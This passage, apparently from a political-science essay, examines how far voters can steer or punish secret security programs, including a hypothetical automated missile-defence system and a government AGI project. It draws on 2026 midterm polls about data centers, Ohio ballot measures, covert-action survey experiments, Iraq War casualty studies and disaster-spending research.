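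AI ranked low when pollsters asked voters to compare it with other issues. An October poll by the New York Times and Siena found that less than 1% of the electorate considered AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote for Congress, and Gallup found that voters ranked the subject tenth out of eleven. The Cato Institute (2026) reports both results. It is a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulating AI, so it has some interest in playing the issue down. But Guisinger found much the same gap for trade.

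| Measure | Trade, 2006 | AI and data centers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly about the issue | 49% very or extremely important | 56% crucial or major factor |
| Asked for a single top issue | 1 person in 36,501 | Less than 1% |
| Effect on the vote | About 5 points (agreement on CAFTA) | Not known |

The questions in the two years weren't identical. The 2006 question about the country's top problem was open-ended, so trade was more likely to get a low score than if it had been on a list.

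An issue can decide an election without being many people's top concern. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown attacked the sitting Republican senator, Jon Husted, as "the face of data centers". FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Brown won by 50% to 45.1%. If about 2.5% of voters switched from Husted to Brown over data centers, that alone would account for the margin. The exit polls can't show whether they did. It was a bad year for Republicans everywhere, mostly because of prices and the president, and Brown might have won without mentioning data centers.

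There is also some direct evidence that people can dislike data centers but vote on something else. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed having a data center in their community voted for Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed having one, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. For many of them, party loyalty or other issues outweighed their opposition.

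Finally, the exit poll asked about AI and data centers together. A retired couple whose electricity bill has gone up would call this item a major factor, and so would a programmer who worries that AI companies are training systems they can't control. The poll doesn't show how many of the 56% have each concern. That breakdown would matter to an official running a government AGI project, because moving the data center would satisfy the couple but not the programmer.

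### What happened when data centers were on the ballot

Local ballot measures show voters' views more clearly, because people voted only on data centers. According to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026), voters nationwide had rejected data centers in 44 of 47 such measures and sided with them in one, and officials were still counting votes on the other two. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which voted against requiring public hearings before the approval of large industrial projects.

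The 44 results tracked in Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) include bans, zoning referendums, votes on agreements with developers and advisory questions. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes one of the strictest measures, a ten-year ban that voters in Kansas passed on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can lift the ban.

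Nearly half of the measures were in Ohio, which had 125 local moratoriums on data centers before the election, according to *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026). WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists the unofficial results, some of which appear below.

| Place | What voters approved | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
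| Perry | Noise limits, and a bond from developers who want tax incentives | 87% |
| Trenton | Ban on data centers above 25 megawatts | 80% |
| Wilmington | Reversal of rezoning next to a proposed site | At least 79% |
| Urbana | Removal of the mayor | 73% |
| Piqua | Removal of three city commissioners | At least 70% |
| Piqua | Ban on data centers above 25 megawatts | 67% |
| Grove City | A citywide vote on any very large development | 54.6% |

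Some of these votes steer future decisions, some punish past ones, and Piqua's did both. Its commissioners approved a data center for Meta in November 2025. A year later, voters removed three of them, including the mayor and vice mayor, and banned future large data centers. But WVXU reports that projects already permitted or under construction will mostly go ahead. Even in a small city where residents could see what was happening, the vote came too late to undo many decisions.

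Most of the six links between a vote and a decision held in these places. People knew about the projects, could understand them, cared about them and knew which officials were responsible. The ballot gave them a clear alternative and came early enough to affect future projects. As Besley and Coate would predict, a separate vote also let people express a view they might have set aside when choosing a senator.

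The big majorities don't represent Ohio as a whole, though. Campaigners in communities with a proposed project had good reason to force a vote, and a statewide coalition helped them draft the wording. In a statewide poll by Ohio Northern University that FOX 2 Detroit cites, 55% of adults opposed data centers in their communities and 57% supported legal restrictions and limits on their power use, both well below 80%.

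### What voters were judging

Ohioans gave WVXU's reporter mostly practical reasons for their votes. Data centers use a lot of electricity, and people already struggling with their bills feared further increases. Others mentioned noise, pollution and water. Keith Durkin, who directs the public policy institute at Ohio Northern University, told FOX 2 Detroit that worries about bills and the electricity grid were just as strong in cities as in suburbs and farming areas. Angela Huffman, who helped organize the opposition in Upper Sandusky, said she objects to tax incentives for developers and to how little say residents have, but isn't against AI in general.

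Opposition to data centers also had something to do with AI itself. CBS News found that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that those voters also tend to oppose data centers near them. In exit polls that the Cato Institute cites, 58% of voters in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi said AI would hurt society. Unease about AI may have made people less willing to put up with a noisy data center. It's also possible that the data centers and the bills made them dislike AI.

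But even a voter thinking mainly about AI could vote only on the building. A 25-megawatt limit applies equally to a data center that trains the world's most advanced AI and one that stores photographs. It doesn't affect how thoroughly a developer tests a system, who may stop a training run, or what the system may do without a person's approval. A developer who loses a vote in Piqua can train the same model in the same way somewhere else.

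People can also notice noise or a doubled electricity bill without a cue from an expert. They would need one to judge AI testing and safety, and classification would make it hard to get. An anxious public might still demand that the government be careful with AI, much as the public of May 2001 wanted it to do more against terrorism, but people would have trouble telling whether the government had complied.

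Some of the objections in Ohio did concern secrecy. Residents complained to WVXU that officials hadn't been open about the projects, and people can object to that without knowing what the officials are hiding. Nationally, about seven in ten voters in the AP Voter Poll said Congress wasn't doing enough to check the president, Boston 25 News reports. A newly elected member of Congress could reasonably take this as a reason to ask more questions about secret programs, but she would have to work out for herself which ones.

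## What experiments show about secrecy, success and leaders' fear of voters

It is hard to tell from Guisinger's survey whether a senator's positions changed anyone's vote. A survey experiment avoids this problem. Researchers write several versions of a short scenario that differ in only one detail, such as whether the government kept an operation secret, and randomly assign each person one version to read. If enough people take part, the groups will contain about the same mix of Republicans, pensioners, pessimists and so on, so a clear difference in their answers must come from the detail. The researchers don't need to know what else affects people's answers, but they learn only how people react to a made-up case.

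### Whether people mind secrecy or failure

Covert action is a government's attempt to influence events abroad while hiding its role. Americans usually say they dislike it. In a 2012 poll about stopping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, more of them favoured open military action than covert action. But Myrick (2020) points out in *Why So Secretive?* that they may object because they expect covert action to fail or to involve nasty methods, not because it is secret. To separate these reasons, she ran three survey experiments in November 2018, each with about 1,000 American adults.

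All participants read two scenarios. In one, a foreign dictator tortures his people and threatens regional stability, and rebels have so far failed to overthrow him. In the other, a civil war is about to spill over a border. In the first experiment, the US government responded with either money and weapons or a small military force. It told the American public about one of the two operations and kept the other completely secret. Participants rated their approval from 1 to 7, then rated it again after learning that many civilians but no Americans had died, and that after a year the operation had either succeeded or failed.

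Before people knew the result, secrecy lowered their average approval by 0.60 points, from 4.17 to 3.57. Once they knew it, secrecy lowered approval by only 0.16 points, while success raised it by 1.20 points compared with failure. People didn't consistently mind secrecy more when the government sent troops than when it sent money.

In the second experiment, some people also read that more than 80% of the public opposed interfering in the country. This lowered their approval but didn't make them object more to secrecy. The result is discouraging if voters are expected to defend their control over policy, because a government that secretly does what 80% of the public opposes is clearly evading that control.

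Secrecy bothered people most in the third experiment, where the government hid the operation even though military experts had agreed that secrecy would make no difference to the outcome. Secrecy lowered approval by 0.89 points before people knew the outcome and by 0.55 points afterwards. The averages below, calculated from Myrick's regression results, show approval after people knew the outcome.

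| | Open, failed | Secret, failed | Open, succeeded | Secret, succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 3.2 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Third experiment (secrecy served no military purpose) | 3.3 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

People therefore punished failure much more than secrecy. Even when the secrecy was pointless, they preferred a secret success to an open failure. Myrick concludes that leaders have an incentive to use covert action when they expect it to work, even if the public might find out. Asking people twice might have made them focus on the new information, but when she repeated the first experiment with another 1,000 people who gave a single rating at the end, secrecy mattered even less to them.

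The ratings people gave before they knew the result are more relevant to steering, though. If an engineer leaks Tern's firing rule before the system goes live, the minister has no success to point to. In the first experiment, secrecy at that stage lowered the government's approval about half as much as failure did later. A minister who expects an early leak therefore has some reason to be open. She has less reason if she thinks she can keep the secret until the system has shot down its first missile.

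The public also cares why officials keep a secret. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (Myrick 2023) found that people generally dislike secret negotiations but accept them more readily when the talks involve sensitive information or when secrecy makes an agreement more likely. They are less forgiving when a government is trying to avoid criticism at home. In an experiment, the researcher can state the government's motive, but Tern's voters would have only their minister's explanation. She would say that publishing the firing rule would help an enemy, which might be true, but voters could not tell whether she was also avoiding an argument she might lose.

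### Whether fear of voters restrains covert action

Elections could restrain covert action if leaders expect a backlash when the public finds out. Political scientists have argued about this because of democratic peace theory, which holds that democracies don't fight each other, partly because their citizens object. During the Cold War the United States covertly overthrew several governments that scholars count as democratic, including those of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. Some defenders of the theory reply that leaders acted covertly because the public would have objected. Crandall, Cox and colleagues (2018) likewise argue in *Covert Operations, Wars, Detainee Destinations, and the Psychology of Democratic Peace* that public opinion about what is legitimate stops democracies from openly attacking one another, so when they want to attack, they do it in secret.

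In a survey experiment reported in *Democratic Peace and Covert Military Force*, Carnegie, Kertzer and Yarhi-Milo (2023) found that people were more favourable to covert interventions against democracies than democratic peace theory assumes. Even the people who most valued transparency weighed it against the benefits they expected from covert action. George Kennan, an American diplomat who helped found the country's covert operations, thought the public would not tolerate them. The researchers think he was too pessimistic. They suggest that leaders may attack democracies covertly partly because they expect public support if the operation is exposed, and that leaders are right to expect it.

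Voters have little control under either account. If Crandall and colleagues are right, leaders who fear voters will hide an operation rather than abandon it. If Carnegie and colleagues are right, leaders have less to fear from voters.

There is some evidence that the risk of exposure stops operations. Myrick cites a 2018 study by Joseph and Poznansky, who found that the US government avoids covert action in countries with dense communication networks, where people are more likely to expose it. Officials seem to have held back because they anticipated a backlash, though they may have feared one abroad as much as one at home.

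### Who tells voters that a program worked

If voters mostly judge results, they usually have to rely on officials to report the results of a secret program. Experiments suggest that people trust secret information more than they should. *The Secrecy Heuristic* reports that people asked to make recommendations about foreign political candidates gave secret information more weight than public information. People also rated government documents higher in quality when they believed the documents had been secret.

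This habit might be sensible, since governments spend a lot of money collecting secrets and perhaps bother to hide only the better information. But officials can exploit it. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two survey experiments to study selective leaks, in which unnamed officials reveal part of a secret. It argues that these leaks can raise support for using force because people infer that the policy is working. Tern's minister wouldn't need to publish any test results. An anonymous official could tell a newspaper that the software had performed extremely well, and people might find the claim more convincing because the tests were classified.

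### What politicians do when they know what voters want

*Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) provides the strongest experimental evidence that elections can steer security policy. Its experiments included politicians as well as voters, which is unusual. Starting in July 2015, the researchers contacted 288 current and former members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, and 87 took part. Of the 87, about three-quarters were former members, and 43% had been a minister or deputy minister.

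*Supplementary Information For "Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies"* contains the scenario the politicians read. Ten armed terrorists come out of a tunnel near the Lebanese border, planning to take hostages from an Israeli town. The army catches some, but others escape into Lebanon, and the government considers attacking their bases there. The security establishment is divided. One group of politicians read that more than 75% of voters wanted the attack and that citizens were demonstrating for it, while the other group read that more than 75% opposed it and that citizens were demonstrating against it.

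Politicians were more willing to use force when the public supported it. They also believed that a government that defied public opinion on war would suffer serious political damage. Because each politician read a randomly assigned version, public opinion must have affected the answers. The size of the effect is less certain, because with two groups of about 43 people, the difference between them has a margin of error of up to 21 percentage points either way. The former members also had no seats to lose, although they had faced voters before.

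This is steering, because the politicians answered before any attack had taken place. But the scenario gave them unusually good information about what voters wanted, including polls, extensive media coverage, demonstrations and letters to representatives. None of these would exist for a deeply secret program, so a minister deciding on Tern's firing rule would have to guess how people would react if they knew about it.

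An official who sincerely tries to do what voters would accept might still misjudge what that is, even on public matters. Liaqat (2020), in *No Representation without Information*, surveyed politicians and citizens in Pakistan and found politicians had highly inaccurate beliefs about what citizens wanted. If a program is secret, voters won't write in to correct the official's mistake.

Politicians may also follow opinion less closely in their work than in a survey. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, compared 4,192 votes by American state legislators with the results of referendums on the same 33 laws. Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time, but their own ideology explained their votes much better than their constituents' opinions did. He found no reliable sign that competitive elections or media attention made them follow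 their districts more closely. The votes were on state laws, not security decisions, and legislators may pay more attention to voters when soldiers could die. Still, the result suggests that voters get what they want mainly by electing people who already agree with them.

### Choosing candidates by their positions

Tomz and colleagues tested this kind of selection too. They showed 1,067 Israelis pairs of invented parties and 1,420 Americans pairs of invented candidates, and asked which they would vote for. They randomized each party's or candidate's positions on security, economics and religion, along with details such as the leader's sex and years in politics. Positions on security ranged from "definitely dovish" to "definitely hawkish".

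Security policy influenced people's choice of candidate about as much as economic or religious policy did. According to the *Supplementary Information*, Americans who called themselves definitely dovish were about 32 percentage points more likely to choose a definitely dovish candidate than a definitely hawkish one. Definitely hawkish Americans preferred the hawkish candidate by about 18 points. In Israel the gaps were 37 points for doves and 42 for hawks. A leader's sex made a difference of a point or two, and long political experience made a difference of up to about 9 points.

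So voters can use an election to choose a general direction for security policy if they know where the candidates stand. This finding agrees with the surveys of 1980 and 1984. It also avoids the objection that people attribute their own views to candidates they already like, because the candidates were fictional.

However, the researchers showed people the positions in a neat table and checked that they had read it. The main results exclude those who failed these attention checks (31% of the Americans), though inattentive people can vote in real elections. The positions were also so broad that a clearly dovish voter could choose between two candidates for defence minister without learning whether either would let Tern fire on its own.

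### Why candidates try to look strong

Pressure from voters can also move policy away from what they want. In *Issue-Image Tradeoffs and the Politics of Foreign Policy*, Friedman argues that people judge presidential candidates on character as well as policy, and that they treat policy positions as evidence of character. People take hawkish positions as a sign of a strong leader, so a candidate may gain by being more hawkish than most voters would like.

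Voters have good reason to judge a candidate's character. Presidents often face crises that nobody discussed during the campaign, and they can't publish detailed plans for a confrontation without helping the other side. But voters can rarely see directly how someone would behave under pressure, so they use whatever clues they have, including a promise to build more weapons.

In an experiment, Friedman showed people hypothetical presidential candidates with positions chosen at random from a list of 52. People reliably saw the hawkish candidates as stronger leaders, although they did not consistently prefer hawkish policies on their merits. This held for every issue and nearly every demographic group.

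In three decades of American election surveys, Friedman also found that voters thought candidates who seemed likely to raise defence spending would be stronger leaders, even though most voters didn't want to raise it. Voters were also more likely to support the more hawkish candidate, even when Friedman controlled for their party, their ideology and how far they agreed with the candidate's position. John F. Kennedy's advisers seem to have understood this in 1960, when he campaigned for a military buildup at a time when fewer than a quarter of Americans wanted higher defence spending.

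The American results from Tomz and colleagues suggest that this advantage has limits. About 65% of the people in their survey leaned dovish, and the published coefficients imply that a candidate who leaned dovish would have done about 10 points better overall than a definitely hawkish one. The two findings are compatible because looking strong may win a hawkish candidate some votes while disagreement over policy loses her others. The balance will depend on how many voters pay attention to the policy. Looking strong should matter more when voters know little about a program beyond whether a candidate supports or opposes it.

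That describes most secret programs fairly well. Suppose Tern becomes an election issue and 60% of voters would prefer an officer to approve each launch. The opposition's leader agrees with them, but she worries that the minister will accuse her of leaving the country defenceless while it waits for an officer's approval. So she promises to keep the automatic rule and build more interceptors. The election has influenced both candidates, but the majority still doesn't get the policy it wants. A candidate who proposed more safety testing for a government AGI project might have the same worry if a rival country were building one too.

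### What the scenarios leave out

Most of these experiments begin by telling people what a secret program would hide from them. Within a few minutes, Myrick's respondents learned that an operation existed, what it was for, that the government had kept it secret, and how it had turned out, all from a source they had no reason to doubt. Even respondents in the "completely secret" condition were told about the operation. The researchers thus supplied the first two of the six links between a vote and a decision, then measured whether people cared. Myrick checked that people found her scenarios plausible, and over 90% of a separate group of 400 called them somewhat or very realistic. But people can find a scenario realistic and still be unlikely to hear of such an operation in real life.

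The scenarios also made success easy to judge, because it depended on whether a dictator fell. Tern might go ten years without facing a missile, and during that time nobody, including its engineers, could tell voters whether it had succeeded or failed, as Myrick's final paragraph did for her scenarios. Her results therefore apply better to covert wars than to technical programs whose worst failures are rare.

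The experiments also mostly left out party. Myrick's scenarios referred only to "the US government". She expects people would criticise the other party's president for secrecy while excusing their own. She cites earlier experiments by Christenson and Kriner, in which partisanship and views on the policy mattered much more than concern about presidential power. If she is right, many of the voters who object to a secret program would never have voted for the government anyway, so their anger will lose it few votes.

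Approval on a seven-point scale also doesn't translate directly into votes. *Voter Information Campaigns and Political Accountability* (Thad Dunning and colleagues, 2019) reports coordinated field trials in countries including Brazil, Mexico and Uganda. Before real elections, researchers gave randomly chosen voters nonpartisan information about how politicians had performed, and overall they found no evidence that this changed how people voted. The information mostly concerned ordinary matters such as public spending and services, so the trials don't show how people would react to a secret weapon. But they do suggest that the minister could lose few votes even if every household in the country received a truthful leaflet about Tern.

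A scandal might reduce her support far more than a leaflet or a survey scenario would suggest. Myrick's respondents read only one line about civilian casualties. If Tern shot down an airliner, people would see the wreckage on television for weeks and learn the passengers' names.

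## What election returns and roll-call votes show

Election results give some idea of how many votes incumbents lose because of a visible disaster. The best evidence comes from wars and natural disasters, which hit some places harder than others, so researchers can compare how those places voted.

### What the Iraq War cost Republicans

In *The Electoral Cost of War*, Karol and Miguel (2007) concluded that the Iraq War hurt President Bush electorally in November 2004, although he won with a larger share of the vote than in 2000 and many observers thought the war had done him no harm. By the election, the war had killed about 1,100 Americans and wounded about 8,500. Karol and Miguel compared the change in Bush's vote share between the two elections with the number of dead and wounded from each of the 50 states and Washington, D.C.

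In the 2004 presidential election, Bush's share of the vote was 0.6 percentage points lower for each additional Iraq casualty per 100,000 residents of a state. The average state had 3.39 casualties per 100,000, which lowered his share by about 2 points, though the estimate ranges from about 0.6 to 3.4 points. Karol and Miguel estimate that without these casualties he would have won 52.6% of the national vote instead of 50.8%, and carried four more states.

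States with many casualties might have been turning against Bush for some other reason. Karol and Miguel checked this by looking at casualties from roughly the nine months after the election, which could not have affected the vote. If something else about these states explained the result, the later casualties should also have been associated with a weaker vote for Bush, but they weren't.

Voters seem to have reacted mostly to news coverage, not to the loss of people they knew. Karol and Miguel found no clear effect in the dead soldiers' home counties beyond the statewide effect. Newspapers in a soldier's home state published about 15 articles on each death, nearly half of them outside the soldier's local media market. A government can prevent most of this coverage for deaths in a secret program. If an engineer died while testing Tern, her obituary might mention only an accident at work.

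In 2006, the Democrats won control of the House. Grose and Oppenheimer (2007), in *The Iraq War, Partisanship, and Candidate Attributes*, measured the swing towards them since 2004 in 186 Republican-held districts and 137 Democratic-held ones, controlling for scandals, campaign spending and whether the incumbent was running. In the Republican districts, the swing was about one point larger for every two local soldiers who had died that year. Republicans who had voted in 2002 to authorize the war also did one or two points worse than those who had not voted on it, but this difference could easily be chance.

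Voters punished the president's party but largely spared the 54 Democrats who had voted for the war and were running for re-election. In Democratic districts, neither local deaths nor the member's vote on the war made a detectable difference.

Voters also punished some Republicans much more than others for supporting the war. J. D. Hayworth of Arizona and Paul Ryan of Wisconsin both voted for it. By Grose and Oppenheimer's count, nine soldiers from Hayworth's district died in 2006, compared with two from Ryan's. Hayworth lost his seat, and they estimate that he would have kept it if his district had suffered the average number of deaths.

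*Iraq Casualties and the 2006 Senate Elections* (Kriner and Shen 2007) found the same pattern in that year's Senate races and described it as a democratic brake on military adventurism. Good Authority, a political science site, estimates that Republican senators in the hardest-hit states lost two to four points as a result, which may have decided close races in Missouri and Virginia. But Musgrave's review of this research, *Iraq Casualties and GOP Vote Share*, calls even the largest effects "distressingly small". They could tip a close presidential election but fall well short of a general revolt against officials who had managed a war badly.

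Researchers disagree on whether voters care more about recent deaths than earlier ones. Karol and Miguel found that losses early in the war reduced Bush's vote about as much as later ones. UC Davis' *War Casualties and the Presidential Election* describes a study by Gartner and Segura in which voters punished members of Congress whose districts had unusually many casualties in the weeks before the 2006 election. If recent losses influence voters more, an official has an extra reason to delay bad news until after the vote.

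Because these studies compare places, they cannot measure any effect the war had on the Republican vote nationwide. Karol and Miguel accept that the war may have helped Bush nationally, for example by making people think about terrorism, an issue on which voters trusted him. By 2006 the national effect was probably negative. Grose and Oppenheimer's model predicts a swing of 4.4 points against a Republican who had backed the war, even if nobody from the district had died in the war that year, and Iraq presumably caused some of that swing.

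Politicians therefore lost votes because of the war, and some lost their seats. But the 2006 election came more than three years after the invasion and didn't immediately change the policy. Two months later, Bush announced that he would send more troops.

### Whether voters judged the decision or its result

Gelpi, Reifler and Feaver (2007), in *Iraq the Vote*, surveyed about 1,000 Americans just before the 2004 election. They asked whether people approved of the original decision to invade Iraq and whether they expected the United States to succeed there, then estimated how likely people with each combination of views were to vote for Bush.

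| Chance of voting for Bush | Invasion was right | Invasion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| US will succeed | 83% | 26% |
| US will fail | 53% | 13% |

People who thought the war was right but hopeless were about twice as likely to support Bush as people who thought it was wrong but winnable. So voters may judge a decision on its merits as well as its outcome, which would allow elections to do more than punish failure.

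However, people who already liked Bush were more likely to say that his war was right, a problem Gelpi and colleagues acknowledge, so the table probably exaggerates how many votes the war moved. The casualty studies are more convincing on this point because a state's voters didn't choose how many of its soldiers would die.

Voters also had to judge the invasion partly on secret intelligence about Iraq's weapons. Gelpi and colleagues note that the share of Americans who believed Iraq had been running an active weapons program fell greatly over time. By then, American troops were already in Iraq. If Tern's minister justified the firing rule by citing a classified threat, voters might have to wait as long to find out whether she was right.

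### Paying for disasters instead of preventing them

Wars show that voters can punish officials for harm. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) tests whether voters also reward officials for preventing it. The study compares two kinds of federal spending across more than 3,000 US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending comes after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who have lost their crops. Preparedness spending comes beforehand, such as money for flood control and hurricane planning. The study compares each county with itself in other years and adjusts for national trends, so it doesn't matter that some counties always flood more or always vote Republican.

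Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. The estimated effect of the same increase in preparedness spending is slightly negative, and even the top of its margin of error is a gain of only about 0.1 points.

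| | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Average federal spending per year, 1985–2004 | $3.05 billion | $195 million |
| Change in vote when spending rises from $1 to $10 per person | +0.77 points | −0.23 points (could be zero) |
| Later damage avoided per dollar, in one election cycle | None detected | $7.37 |

Healy and Malhotra derived the last figure by comparing preparedness spending with the damage that followed. An extra 1% of preparedness spending over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%, or $49.4 million, which is $7.37 saved per dollar spent. Because flood walls last longer than one presidential term, Healy and Malhotra also counted savings from later years, allowing for interest and wear, which brought the total to about $15 per dollar.

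These estimates are rough. The published standard error implies that each dollar spent saved between about $1.60 and $13 in a single cycle. The estimate is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the best project it turned down may have been worth less. But even the low end is a good return, and the spending earned the president no votes.

Federal spending shifted toward relief, which voters rewarded. In the years before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. By 2004 it was spending 5 cents, or 1 cent excluding a firefighting program mostly concerned with terrorism. In a related explanation, federal disaster officials told Healy and Malhotra that critics of the government had focused on its failure to help victims after an earthquake in 1989 and a hurricane in 1992.

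Voters ignored preparedness projects even when they began and ended within a single term, so people may not overlook preparedness only because its benefits arrive under a later president. They ignored large projects as much as small ones. Relief payments to individuals won votes, but relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not. Voters may therefore be responding to money they receive personally more than to good disaster management.

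Safety work inside a security program has most of the features that made preparedness unrewarding. If Tern's engineers find an error in the firing software, the benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. That benefit is spread over everyone who flies, and no voter receives a payment. Bueno de Mesquita's model of counterterrorism predicted that governments would neglect this kind of work, and the county results suggest that the problem is real.

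Safety work probably earns even less credit from voters than flood control does, partly because it is secret and partly because accidents with a system like Tern would probably be far rarer than floods and storms. Floods and storms are common enough for voters to learn from them. In 95% of Healy and Malhotra's observations, the county had suffered at least one event that caused $50,000 of damage in the previous three years.

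Research on attitudes is more encouraging. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who argue that legislators underestimate how much voters want preparedness and could win votes by offering it. Washington University in St. Louis' *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports Bechtel and Mannino's finding that people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information about its advantages, not because they lack experience of disasters.

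These findings are consistent with the election returns if people value preparedness but don't notice when they get it. Voters might then reward a politician who explained what she had done. A governor can do that by standing in front of a new flood wall and describing the last flood, but Tern's minister would have to reveal which errors her engineers had found, which would help anyone planning to attack the system.

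### Whose opinion Congress follows on defence

The evidence so far concerns rewards and punishments for past conduct. Elections can also steer future policy if legislators vote as their constituents want. Researchers can test this by comparing local opinion with roll-call votes, which record how each member voted. In a 1991 article, the political scientist Larry Bartels did this for the defence buildup that began under President Reagan in 1981. He found that House members were more likely to vote for higher defence spending if their constituents wanted it. Because these votes decided future budgets, the finding is evidence that elections can steer policy.

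The public also seems to adjust its demands to what the government does. Gelpi and colleagues cite research by Christopher Wlezien showing that people want less of an increase in defence spending when the country already spends more. But they also cite Witko, who found that Americans responded to what policy elites said about the Soviet Union rather than to what it did. If so, officials can help create the demand that Congress then follows.

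Pomirchy and Schonfeld (2019), in *Does Responsiveness Stop at the Water's Edge?*, studied House votes on particular trade, security and immigration bills. National polls interview too few people in each district to measure opinion there directly, so Pomirchy and Schonfeld estimated how opinion varies between kinds of people, then weighted the estimates by how many of each kind live in a district.

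They found that members responded to their median constituent, the person in the middle of the district's range of opinion, on all three subjects. Members responded less on trade than on security, which fits Guisinger's finding that few voters knew how their senators had voted on CAFTA. However, members followed constituents of their own party more closely than the median constituent on security bills, while on trade bills they followed the median constituent more closely.

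Suppose 45% of a district wants a new missile, including 75% of its Republicans. A Republican member who follows her party's voters will support the missile, even though most of the district doesn't want it. She may fear losing a primary election, in which her party's voters choose its candidate, or she may agree with them. Pomirchy and Schonfeld's further tests suggest that voters weren't just copying their representative's opinion. Still, Matsusaka's results for state legislators suggest that members can match their voters' views without feeling pressure from them.

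Even a legislature that followed public opinion perfectly on defence budgets could leave the most dangerous decisions untouched. Say voters want less military spending, and parliament responds by cutting Tern's budget from $4 billion to $3 billion. The firing rule isn't in the budget, so it stays as it was. To save the $1 billion, the ministry could buy fewer interceptors, which people would notice, or shorten the software tests, which they wouldn't. The cut might therefore make an accident more likely, even though many people voted for it because they distrusted the system. Cutting the budget of a government AGI project could backfire in the same way.

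### Sharks and bad luck

Achen and Bartels argued that voters often punish officials for bad results the officials had no influence over, even though doing so makes little sense. In their most famous example, they found that President Woodrow Wilson did worse in New Jersey's beach communities in November 1916, after a series of fatal shark attacks on the state's shore that July, although he could hardly have prevented the attacks. According to Karol and Miguel, they also claimed that presidents' parties lose votes after too much or too little rain.

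In 2018, Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined the shark result using fatal attacks across the country over more than a century, and found little evidence that these had affected presidential elections. They also argued that the New Jersey finding depended on debatable choices in analysing the data. Achen and Bartels defended their finding. Fowler and Hall's broader comparison seems more persuasive on shark attacks, because a few beach communities in one election are weak evidence for a claim about voters in general.

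Healy and Malhotra's county data provide a test with more ordinary disasters. After they accounted for relief, a rise in damage from $10 to $100 per person reduced the vote share of the president's party by only about 0.1 points, and the true effect could easily be zero. The estimate roughly doubled when they looked only at the year before the election. Voters may therefore punish presidents a little for recent bad weather, but the county data don't suggest a large effect.

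Even if Achen and Bartels are right, elections could still encourage officials to be careful. If Tern's minister will lose 3 points after a bad hurricane season whatever she does, but would lose another 10 after an accident with an airliner, she still has a reason to test the software. Blaming her for the weather does more harm to voters' ability to select good ministers, because they will sometimes replace a careful minister after a storm and keep a reckless one after a quiet year.

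The Iraq casualties are a mixture of the two cases. Bush chose to invade, so his losses at the polls were partly tied to his own decision. For Hayworth, the difference between nine deaths and two was closer to chance, like bad weather, because he had no say in how many of the soldiers who died came from his district.

### Programs that leave no result or recorded vote

Researchers can do this kind of work only if someone has published what happened and where. Karol and Miguel matched deaths to counties because the Pentagon releases the name and hometown of each soldier who dies. It released only state totals for the wounded, so they couldn't study the wounded by county. For a secret program, the government might publish neither what happened nor where. If an explosion at a classified site killed two of Tern's technicians, nobody could compare the vote in their hometowns with the vote elsewhere,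 and most of their neighbours wouldn't know the program was involved.

The studies therefore cover cases in which voters had an unusually good chance of holding officials responsible. A covert program with losses as heavy as the Iraq War's wouldn't necessarily reduce a president's vote by 2 points, because the war's effect depended on thousands of local news stories. Nobody has measured how much support he would lose if the program came to light years later.

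Roll-call studies need a bill, a recorded vote and a poll on the same subject. Pollsters can't ask about a secret program, and when a legislature funds one inside a larger budget, the recorded vote on that budget doesn't show what each member thought of the program, or even whether she knew it was there.

A fully public failure could also be hard to study if it hit the whole country at once. Healy and Malhotra could compare flooded counties with dry ones. But if a foreign government stole a national project's AGI system, every county would suffer much the same loss, and researchers would have only one national result from which to guess how many votes the president lost because of the theft.

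## Whether Congress carries voters' wishes into secret programs

Voters who can't see a secret program might still control it through legislators who can. A member of Congress with access to the program could ask the questions her constituents would ask, vote to cut its funding if she disliked the answers, and then face those constituents at the next election. This works only if she can find out what the program is doing and has a reason to spend time on work that her constituents will probably never hear about.

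### Patrols and alarms

In the early 1980s, many political scientists thought Congress was neglecting its duty to supervise government agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that Congress mostly supervised them in a less visible way. In what they called police-patrol oversight, legislators look for problems by inspecting samples of an agency's work on their own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, legislators set up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions and complain, and legislators respond to the complaints.

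Legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms to patrols. On patrol, they spend much of their time reviewing decisions that nobody minds. If a fishing company complains that a new harbour rule will ruin it, its representative knows that at least one constituent cares. The company has already done most of the research, and she can take credit for solving the problem.

An alarm works only if legislators respond to it. Hall and Miler (2008) note that researchers know much less about why individual legislators step in than about the rules that allow them to. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, an archived set of student notes, the political scientist Terry Moe objected that legislators will step in only when it helps them electorally.

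If a program is secret, there may be no alarm for Congress to answer. In the Tern example, the airline passengers at risk don't know about the firing rule. The engineers know, but they can't tell a newspaper. The contractors can talk to legislators with the right clearances, but they make money from Tern, so they are more likely to complain about a delay for extra testing than about too little testing.

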